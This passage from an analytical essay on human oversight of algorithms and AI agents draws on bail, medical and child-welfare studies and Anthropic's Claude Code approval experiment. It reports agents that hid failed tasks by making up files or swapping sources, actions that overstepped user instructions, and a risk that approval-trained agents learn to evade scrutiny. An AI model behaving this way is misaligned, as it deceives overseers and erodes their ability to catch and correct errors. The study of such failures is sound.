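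Counting misconduct among released defendants isn't enough to evaluate these overrides, because judges differ in strictness as well as skill. A judge who releases 75 of every 100 defendants may see less misconduct than one who releases 95 merely because the first takes fewer chances. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking but uses a different cutoff will match that figure, so only a judge who ranks defendants differently can do better or worse. In signal detection terms, the comparison holds the threshold fixed and measures discrimination.

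Nobody can observe the algorithm's figure directly, because some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants will be people the judge detained, and a person in jail can't skip a court date. Without assumptions about how detained people would have behaved, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

The court's staffing provides a way around this. Judges work in rotation, so which judge hears a case is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place, and each judge sees roughly the same mix of defendants. The researchers use this in three steps:

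1. They take all defendants at or below some risk score and work out, for each judge, what share the judge released and what share of those released went on to misconduct.
2. They plot the judges as points, draw a line through them and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. Some judges already release nearly everyone in the group, so the line doesn't have to go far beyond the data. Its height at 100 percent estimates how much misconduct there would be if the whole group went free.
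3. They repeat this for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from about 70 to 100 percent.

On average, misconduct rates among defendants released by the judges were 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all judges did no better than a rule that released the same share of defendants at random, though this estimate is much less certain (its standard error is 14 points, against 6 for the 90 percent estimate). The judges who did no better than the random rule resemble the overseer who vetoes wrong and correct outputs equally often.

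The average judge detained defendants who were, on average, no riskier than those released. Among released defendants, 15.9 percent went on to misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if judges had released everyone. Detention still reduced total misconduct, from about 14.7 incidents per 100 defendants to 13.2, because fewer people were free to commit it.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges, like the retailer's planners, were pursuing other goals. If judges cared mainly about violent crime, they should have done better when the researchers counted only arrests for violence, but the results were similar. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the others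 weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness. The ranking of judges wasn't mostly luck either. After allowing for statistical noise, a judge's performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with performance in the second half.

### What the better judges did with private information

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify who belonged to the best 10 percent, so the researchers split the judges into two groups. Each judge in the "low-skill" group had at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the "high-skill" group contained the rest. The high-skill group probably includes some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm. Relative to the algorithm, the high-skill group as a whole lowered misconduct by 1.5 points, while the low-skill group raised it by 3.5 points.

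The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Override rates alone therefore could not distinguish the best judges from the worst. Years of experience, a law degree and political party did not predict skill either. The only characteristic that did was a past career in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

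To find out where the difference came from, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's release decisions using only the data the algorithm had. The model captures how judges typically weigh the recorded facts, so whatever it cannot predict must come from private information or inconsistency. If both groups had decided as predicted, their results would have been almost identical and slightly worse than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than those predictions, and the low-skill judges' were worse.

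The bail study partly separates overrides based on special facts from ordinary slips, which no study known to Grove and Meehl had done. Of the 3.5 points by which the low-skill judges raised misconduct, only about 0.7 came from predictable mistakes with the recorded data. Most of the harm came from these judges going beyond the data, which supports Grove and Meehl's suspicion of claimed exceptions. But the high-skill judges also went beyond the data, and doing so improved their decisions. The study can't fully distinguish bad use of private information from inconsistency, because both appear as decisions the model failed to predict.

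Most of the information that judges had and the algorithm ignored was in a written report. It gave the defendant's address, a fuller description of the charges, and any warning from a pretrial officer that the person might harm somebody. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes. The low-skill judges noticed unusual facts but gave weight to the wrong ones. They were much less willing than the others to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct, and more willing to release people whom an officer had flagged as dangerous, although that did predict it.

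They also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the four shifts after such a case, low-skill judges' release rates dropped by 5.6 points, mostly because they detained people whom the algorithm rated as low-risk. High-skill judges' rates barely moved. Across all the judges, the extra detentions brought no detectable drop in misconduct among the people they released, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

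In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the high-skill and low-skill groups said they used the recorded facts in much the same way when deciding whether to require money bail. The high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and the defendant's ability to pay, and less to demographic facts, especially race. Their actual decisions were consistent with these answers. They more often attached conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail, which works badly if the judge misjudges what a defendant can pay.

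Private information is not enough for a good override, since both groups had it. It also gives less reason to keep the judges' veto if the court can add that information to the algorithm. If an officer's warning predicts misconduct and is already in the report, the court could add it, and Angelova and colleagues suggest using such information this way. The good judges' advantage would then shrink. Even without the extra facts, a more sophisticated algorithm using the same data as the existing one would have beaten about 95 percent of the judges instead of 90.

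### Overseers who caught faulty scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better when an algorithm went wrong. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which families the county should investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a fault caused the system to miscalculate some inputs about families' earlier contact with child services and display some wrong scores. According to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), workers were less likely to follow the score when it misstated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

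Their vetoes were informative in the sense used here. The likely reason, suggested by a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, is that workers could look up the correct history in the county's own data systems. They could compare the score with a record that was probably true and clearly relevant, so they didn't need a feeling that the family was different. These cases are therefore close to Meehl's broken leg. The bail judges had no comparable way to discover that a particular score was wrong.

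The fault also made the test unusually favorable to the workers, because it corrupted facts they could check. When an algorithm weighs correct facts badly, the records contain no such errors, so an organization can't assume that the same workers would catch the problem equally well.

Georgia State University took part in a 2016–2020 randomized trial of an advising program in which software flagged students who might drop out and advisers decided whom to help. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and Stafford, 2025) analyzes the advisers' decisions. According to Lee and colleagues, it estimates that advisers plausibly chose about two-thirds of their interventions using context that the algorithm lacked, and that an adviser's style also affected how students did.

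This is good evidence that advisers had private information and used it, but weaker evidence that they used it well. The researchers studied discretion only among students who received the program, so they did not directly compare advisers who had discretion with advisers who simply followed the alerts. Mistakes also do less harm here than in a bail court, where a judge who detains a harmless defendant sends someone to jail. An adviser who contacts a student who was doing fine wastes an hour, so advisers can reasonably depart from the alerts on fairly weak hunches.

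Overrides can also change who bears the mistakes. Lee and colleagues cite one study of Allegheny County in which the algorithm alone produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation, and workers' judgment reduced it to 9. They also cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges more often overrode the recommended default with harsher terms for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

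### Losing confidence after seeing a mistake

The low-skill judges' reaction to one shocking case resembles a more general response to machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's future forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

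It is reasonable to trust a system somewhat less after it errs, but a person who oversees even a good AI will soon see it err. An AI that is wrong on 5 percent of outputs has a 64 percent chance of making at least one error in the first 20. At that error rate, the overseer from the previous section does best by blocking only about 4 of every 1,000 correct outputs. If a memorable mistake leads this overseer to act as though the AI were wrong 20 percent of the time, the threshold that then seems right will block about 47 of every 1,000 correct outputs. The overseer's ability to spot errors hasn't changed, but the veto now does more harm than good if the stakes are equal.

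Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people chose, not how they responded to single outputs, so the effect on vetoes could be larger or smaller. People are also not always averse to algorithms. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person. The aversion appears mainly after people have seen the algorithm perform, as overseers normally have.

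In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The planners' small adjustments did little for accuracy, but a planner who can change the software's forecast by 2 percent might be less tempted to reject it.

### Giving the AI's evidence too little weight

An overseer who has never seen the AI fail can still override it too often by misjudging how much weight its answer deserves. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed cases with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without contextual information about the patient. The radiologists were more accurate when they had the contextual information, but having the AI's predictions did not improve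 their accuracy on average.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. Odds help show how each error leads to a false veto. The odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so if disease and health are equally likely at the start, evidence that favors disease 3 to 1 and evidence that favors health 9 to 1 together favor health 3 to 1.

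Suppose a radiologist's own reading conflicts with an AI's prediction, and the prediction is stronger evidence, with odds of 9 to 1 in its favor. She should accept the AI's answer. But if she treats those odds as only 2 to 1, she will trust her own reading more and override a prediction that was probably right.

The second error can cause trouble even when she gives the AI full weight. Suppose the AI's prediction favors health by only 2 to 1 and already takes into account everything she noticed in the image. The correct odds are then the AI's, 2 to 1 for health. If she treats her own reading as new evidence, she counts it twice and gets 3 to 2 for disease. The engineer who vetoes a deletion because of an order the agent has already read makes the same mistake. To avoid it, an overseer has to ask what she knows that the AI doesn't, which is harder than asking what she thinks of the case.

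Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. The abstract of a revised version from August 2026 reports the same results and the same two errors. (Agarwal and Moehring later studied the division of work between people and AI in a fact-checking experiment with Alexander Wolitzky.)

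Failing to respond to an algorithm is sometimes reasonable. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university, randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models supplied the score that admissions officers saw. The models placed over 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but showing officers the more favorable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. Where two equally good models disagree, much of the difference is likely to be noise, so officers lost little by ignoring it. But the result would have been the same if officers had ignored the scores completely, and admissions have no agreed right answer against which to check the officers' decisions.

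### Overriding a good lie detector

Reviews of the research put laypeople's success at detecting lies at about the level of chance, so they have reason to rely on an accurate AI. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people short written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, some of them partly false. A slider beside each account showed an AI's verdict, from certain lie to certain truth, and participants then set their own slider. The AI was fictitious. The researchers set its accuracy at either 89 or 54 percent and told participants which.

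The researchers scored the judgments by the chance that a randomly chosen true account would get a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.50. The better AI scored 0.90 and the people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76, so they would have done much better by copying it. In the bell-curve model, their changes cut d′ from about 1.8 to about 1. With the weaker AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

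Participants moved the better AI's "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points toward truth on a 100-point scale, but its "truth" verdicts only about 3 points toward lie. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume honesty and dislike making false accusations. That preference may be sensible, but it doesn't explain the lower score, because shifting every rating toward truth by the same amount would have kept the accounts in the same order and the score at 0.90. The score dropped because people moved some ratings far more than others, and mostly moved the wrong ones.

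Overconfidence probably contributed. Even with the better AI, participants rated their own performance slightly above the middle of a scale that ran from "the algorithm is better" to "I am better". Those who rated themselves higher also departed further from the AI's verdicts. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

Participants also departed more from the AI's verdicts when it expressed more confidence, especially when it was confident that somebody had lied. This could be partly arithmetic, because a person who ignored the AI and stayed near the middle of the slider would end up further from its extreme ratings than from its moderate ones. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right, and no real person faced an accusation. Professional investigators might behave differently, although in the research that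 Loconte and colleagues review, police officers are not much better than laypeople at detecting lies.

### AI overseers that reject correct work

AI overseers also tend to block correct outputs. In 2026, Zihan Chen and colleagues tested five language models as overseers in *Beyond Accuracy* (not the 2025 paper on confidence scores with the same main title). Each model had to accept or reject another AI's restaurant recommendation, which either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one, such as a budget limit. The overseer could always see customer reviews, and when there was a violation, one of the reviews exposed it.

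The researchers varied the account of how the first AI had reached its answer. Some recommendations came with no account, some with a four-step summary, and others with a detailed walkthrough in which the AI claimed to have checked every requirement. Overseers caught at least 99 percent of the bad recommendations whichever account they saw, but they rejected 60 percent of the good ones when given a detailed account, up from 39 percent with no account. If accepting a bad recommendation does as much harm as rejecting a good one, overseers who see no account improve outcomes only when more than about 28 percent of recommendations are wrong. With a detailed account, that threshold rises to about 38 percent.

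The models' stated reasons suggest two causes. In about 60 percent of the false rejections, the overseer reported that it could not tell which restaurant a review was about. When Chen and colleagues labeled the reviews, this problem disappeared. False rejections became much rarer, but still rose as the accounts grew more detailed. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the overseer had rejected a good recommendation because no review confirmed some requirement. A longer list of claims gives an overseer more claims that it may fail to confirm, and these models often treated unconfirmed claims as wrong.

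The effect varied widely by model. Two models from Anthropic changed little, while the worst of three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) went from rejecting 58 percent of good recommendations to rejecting 96 percent when the reviews had no labels. No humans took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people react to detailed accounts in the same way. It does show that an organization can't count on an AI overseer to signal its own mistakes. The worst model reported an average confidence of 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it correctly accepted one.

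## Why overseers approve wrong outputs

The AI overseers that judged restaurant recommendations approved almost no bad ones but rejected many good ones. People who supervise coding agents tend to make the opposite mistake and approve bad outputs. The most direct measurement concerns Claude Code, a coding agent that used to ask its user by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would take over most of these approvals and reported an experiment supporting the change.

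### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was measuring their approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

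The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check, an AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
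| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught 6 of them. If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16. So the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people, much as the second opinions in Berger and colleagues' data were weakest where the AI was wrong. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

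There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and they could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered much. An engineer whose live customer database was at risk might check more carefully. But people who know somebody is evaluating them usually take more care.

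Real users also know what they meant by their instructions, an advantage that the artificial setting largely removed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the classifier, describes dangerous actions that the classifier let through and engineers later examined. In most of them, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. A real user could correct that kind of mistake, but testers working on somebody else's exercise knew much less about what the user meant, so the figure of 6 in 116 may understate what a real user could add.

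The largest gap is that Anthropic does not report how often the testers blocked harmless commands. Someone who blocked 13.6 percent of commands at random would have caught just as many dangerous ones. In normal use, people reject 3 percent of permission prompts. If the testers blocked harmless commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8. Their vetoes would then do more good than harm only if more than 18 percent of commands were dangerous, assuming that blocking a harmless command does as much harm as blocking a dangerous one prevents. If they blocked just 1 harmless command in 1,000, their d′ was about 2 and the threshold falls to 0.7 percent. In that case, they were fairly good at recognizing danger but very reluctant to act on it.

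The earlier post reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. If wrongly blocking an action and missing a dangerous one do equal harm, then at those rates the classifier improves outcomes once about 1 action in 200 is dangerous. This estimate is rough because the miss rate comes from only 52 cases and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

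Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4 percent of the classifier sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Both posts still advise people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves. The experiment doesn't contradict that advice, because it measured how people respond to one dangerous command in a stream of routine ones, not how they review a single database migration with full attention.

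### Errors that seldom appear

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the testers' task in visual search experiments, where people look at a series of displays and report whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed it in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the share of targets missed in their experiment rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of displays with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

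The effect seems to occur at work as well. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that only about 1 percent of all mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so trained readers were able to see those 7.

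Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory differs from a clinic in more than the number of cancers. They could not run the whole comparison in a clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no consistent change. Catches and false alarms therefore tend to fall together. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. The shifts were larger in smaller studies, which may mean that weak results went unpublished and that the average is too high.

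The best threshold rises as errors become rarer, so a higher threshold is not necessarily a mistake. If the stakes stay the same, an overseer about as discerning as these radiologists (a d′ of roughly 1.6) should raise the threshold by nearly three standard deviations when prevalence drops from 50 to 1 percent. The radiologists' false alarm rate fell from 27 to 20 percent, which suggests that they raised theirs by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Even with this much smaller increase, they missed more than twice as many cancers. An overseer who lets through a larger share of errors as errors become rarer may therefore be behaving sensibly, provided that a missed error does no more harm than a false veto.

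Feedback can raise the threshold for worse reasons. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An engineer who approves commands gets similar feedback, because each harmless command runs without trouble, while the damage from a bad one may not appear for days. The engineer could easily underestimate the error rate.

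The rarity of each kind of error probably matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An AI may err on 5 percent of outputs and still make each kind of mistake very rarely. An overseer may then learn to catch its common mistakes but keep missing the rare ones, and a genuine exception like the broken leg is rare almost by definition.

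A newer experiment suggests that inattention plays a larger role. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering could account for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

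This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the threshold moves, since a person who isn't looking can't tell good from bad at any threshold. An organization can ask an engineer to block more readily, but that won't help much if the engineer isn't paying attention. However, the result relies on people's own reports of where their minds were, and the task was much duller than supervising an agent.

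### Divided attention and repeated approvals

Overseers of AI usually have other work to do, which makes them worse at checking. Researchers use the term complacency when people monitor an automated system too little because it normally works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Anthropic's testers were in this position because they had a coding job to finish and every prompt interrupted it.

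The review also covers automation bias, in which people overlook problems that the system failed to point out or follow its wrong recommendations. Experts are susceptible to both complacency and automation bias. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and teams show the bias too. Reminding overseers to check carefully or requiring a second person's approval is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

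Overseers also approve wrong outputs when they have approved so many requests that they stop paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In its experiment, testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout.

Fatigue can explain this drop, but not why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. An organization that shortened the sessions would therefore still have a weak veto. Some of the drop may also reflect differences between people, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

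Real users often go further and remove the prompts because so many are unnecessary, which removes the useful ones too. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

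### Seeing the AI's answer first

Even an attentive overseer may approve a wrong output, because seeing the AI's answer shapes the overseer's own judgment. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants and showed them a supposed AI system's assessment either before or after they gave their own verdict. Wrong assessments made people's judgments worse, particularly when shown first.

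A persuasive explanation could strengthen the anchor. Anthropic's engineers hide the agent's own messages from the classifier so that those messages can't lead it to a bad decision. When they included the messages and the results of the agent's commands in the classifier's input, it performed worse on a set of overeager actions. Human users normally see both the messages and the results.

Anchoring varies widely. The admissions officers studied by Lee and colleagues hardly responded to the score they saw. Lee and colleagues also review research in which Virginia judges who received risk scores gave longer sentences to higher-scoring defendants, although the judges often made allowances for young defendants and relied on the scores less over time. Professionals who have a full file and firm views of their own may be harder to anchor than people who start from the AI's answer.

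In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested what happens when the answer is already filled in. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, used nine facts about each of a set of American high-school students to predict how that student had ranked in a national math test. They received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person, and knew that the two sources were equally accurate. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could change it. Everyone earned more for better predictions.

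The participants who could make changes were not rubber-stamping. They changed 63 percent of the recommendations, yet their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't change anything. They also intervened in the wrong places:

| | Largest errors (worst quarter) | Smaller errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations changed | 60% | 64% |
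| Average size of a change, in percentile points | 9.6 | 11.3 |

If we count every change as a veto, the catch rate was slightly below the false-veto rate, which is worse than chance. People changed the model's recommendations about as often as the other person's but by smaller amounts, which is consistent with some extra deference to the model. However, they corrected large errors less than small ones from both sources, so deference to machines can't be the main explanation.

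A more likely reason is that the participants could not recognize the large errors, because they saw the same nine facts as the model. When a student's profile suggests a middling score and the student does brilliantly, the profile misleads both the person and the model, so the recommendation looks fine. As Recht argues, a person without private information has little to add to a good forecast. Sele and Chugunova's participants also never learned how accurate they had been. The result could be quite different with expert overseers who know more than the model.

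### Recognizing an error without acting on it

In another experiment, experts did notice many of the AI's errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

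The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct scores, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. They were therefore better than chance at telling wrong scores from correct ones. But if vetoing a correct score does as much harm as approving a wrong one, a veto based on their disagreement would help only when the AI erred on more than about 19 percent of its scores.

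The experts' own scores hardly reflected any of this. They revised 21 percent of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17 percent after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues correctly conclude that experts often recognize bad outputs without changing their ratings, but this doesn't mean that the experts accepted the errors. Each expert had given a score before seeing the AI's, so one who spotted a planted error had good reason to keep it. Only about one in six of the revisions made after a planted error moved toward the false score.

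The same reluctance would let errors through if the AI's score counted unless somebody objected, because an expert who privately disagreed might do nothing. Whether inaction is safe depends on the default, and in many workplaces the AI's output goes ahead unless someone stops it.

Even attentive experts miss some errors. One of the videos placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI spotted this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one reported not knowing enough to judge it. If an AI had written the video and these experts had reviewed it, more time and fewer distractions might not have helped.

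Fear of blame may also keep people from acting on their doubts. If an engineer blocks a correct command and the release is late, everyone can see who caused the delay. If the engineer approves a bad one, some of the blame falls on the AI. The overseer then weighs the personal consequences instead of the organization's. Suppose both mistakes harm the organization equally, but the overseer expects three times as much trouble for a false veto as for an approved error. A veto would serve the organization whenever an error is more likely than not, but the overseer will wait until the probability of error reaches 75 percent. For the overseer in the earlier example, with a d′ of about 1.5 and an AI that errs on 5 percent of outputs, this higher threshold would reduce the best achievable catch rate from about one in eight to about 3 percent.

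There is much less evidence for this mechanism than for the others. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode faulty scores even though each override needed a supervisor's approval, so the prospect of having to justify an override doesn't always deter people. Fear of blame also poorly explains the behavior of Anthropic's testers, who had little to fear from blocking a command in a test environment.

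### Agents that make oversight harder

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that these failures result largely from how companies build and deploy agents. Developers mostly measure speed, accuracy and output, and treat oversight as a separate matter. The person who must oversee an agent is also using it to get a job done, and so benefits personally from approving. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, and the interface presents them in whatever form suits the agent's processing.

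Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer." It extends what Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as the irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lost skills. They also cite reports from developers who feel distant from the code they are supposed to review.

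Tired overseers may also create a feedback loop. Companies often treat people's approvals as a sign that an AI system did well, both in training and in evaluation. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly. If training rewards those approvals, the system will come to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next overseer even less likely to look closely. If a developer had used the testers' decisions in Anthropic's experiment as labels, 86 percent of the dangerous commands would have counted as acceptable.

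Agents might also learn which failures people tend to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that couldn't complete a task hid the failure by making up files or replacing a source they couldn't reach. Even an alert and skilled overseer would then lack the information needed for a veto if they read only the agent's report.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorize while a long plan is already under way. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but doubt that these would solve the problem, since users rarely read explanations closely and a wrong explanation can bias their judgment. They also argue against expecting better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, because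 training on human approval can't be relied on if the people giving it have stopped paying attention.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Anthropic's figures show that people catch less as a session goes on, but someone who does worse after 50 prompts may be fine the next morning, so the figures aren't evidence of lasting damage. Oversight can also fail without long exposure, since Sele and Chugunova's participants were new to their task and still chose the wrong recommendations to correct. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and do not show that it has happened. Their case is strongest on present working conditions, where the same person must do the job, follow the agent and judge every request.

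### What a 97 percent approval rate can mean

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to say no. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to do, and it arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. The user also knows better than anyone what they want. A permission prompt, by contrast, appears in the middle of the work and shows a single, often cryptic command.

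But the 39 percent figure doesn't show that people are good at catching bad plans. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of a new requirement. Nobody has reported how many bad plans users approve.

Reading an agent's plan carefully may make people less careful later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines how software developers oversee agents and the rules of thumb they use. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the mistake.

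The approval rate by itself can't distinguish a good overseer from a useless one. An overseer vetoes a share p·h + (1 − p)·f of all outputs and approves the rest. Very different people can therefore arrive at 97 percent:

| Overseer | AI's error rate | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Catches every error but is slightly too cautious | 1% | 100% | 2% | 97% |
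| Catches as few as Anthropic's testers did | 1% | 13.6% | 2.9% | 97% |
| Vetoes at random | any | 3% | 3% | 97% |

If only 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99.9 percent of commands. An overseer who is poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones may also do best by rarely using the veto. A low approval rate is no more reassuring than a high one, since Sele and Chugunova's participants changed most of the recommendations they saw and made the results worse.

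Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them enough to detect errors. We have to look at outputs that somebody knows to be wrong to find it, so the 13.6 percent from Anthropic's experiment is much stronger evidence of a problem than the 97 percent from everyday use, even though the experiment used an artificial setting and a single prompt per person.

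## What happens to a veto as the AI becomes more accurate

In the earlier calculation, the overseer improved outcomes when the AI erred on 20 percent of outputs but made them worse when it erred on 5 percent. The calculation assumed that the overseer caught 60 percent of errors and blocked 10 percent of correct outputs in both cases. But a more accurate AI may also change how well the overseer catches errors. Each check is less likely to find an error, so people have less reason to check, and they may pay less attention regardless of their incentives. The remaining errors may be harder to see. Overseers also get fewer chances to learn from errors, and their skills may fade. Like the low-prevalence effect, all of these changes would lower the catch rate, but they have different causes, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

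### The price of a careful check

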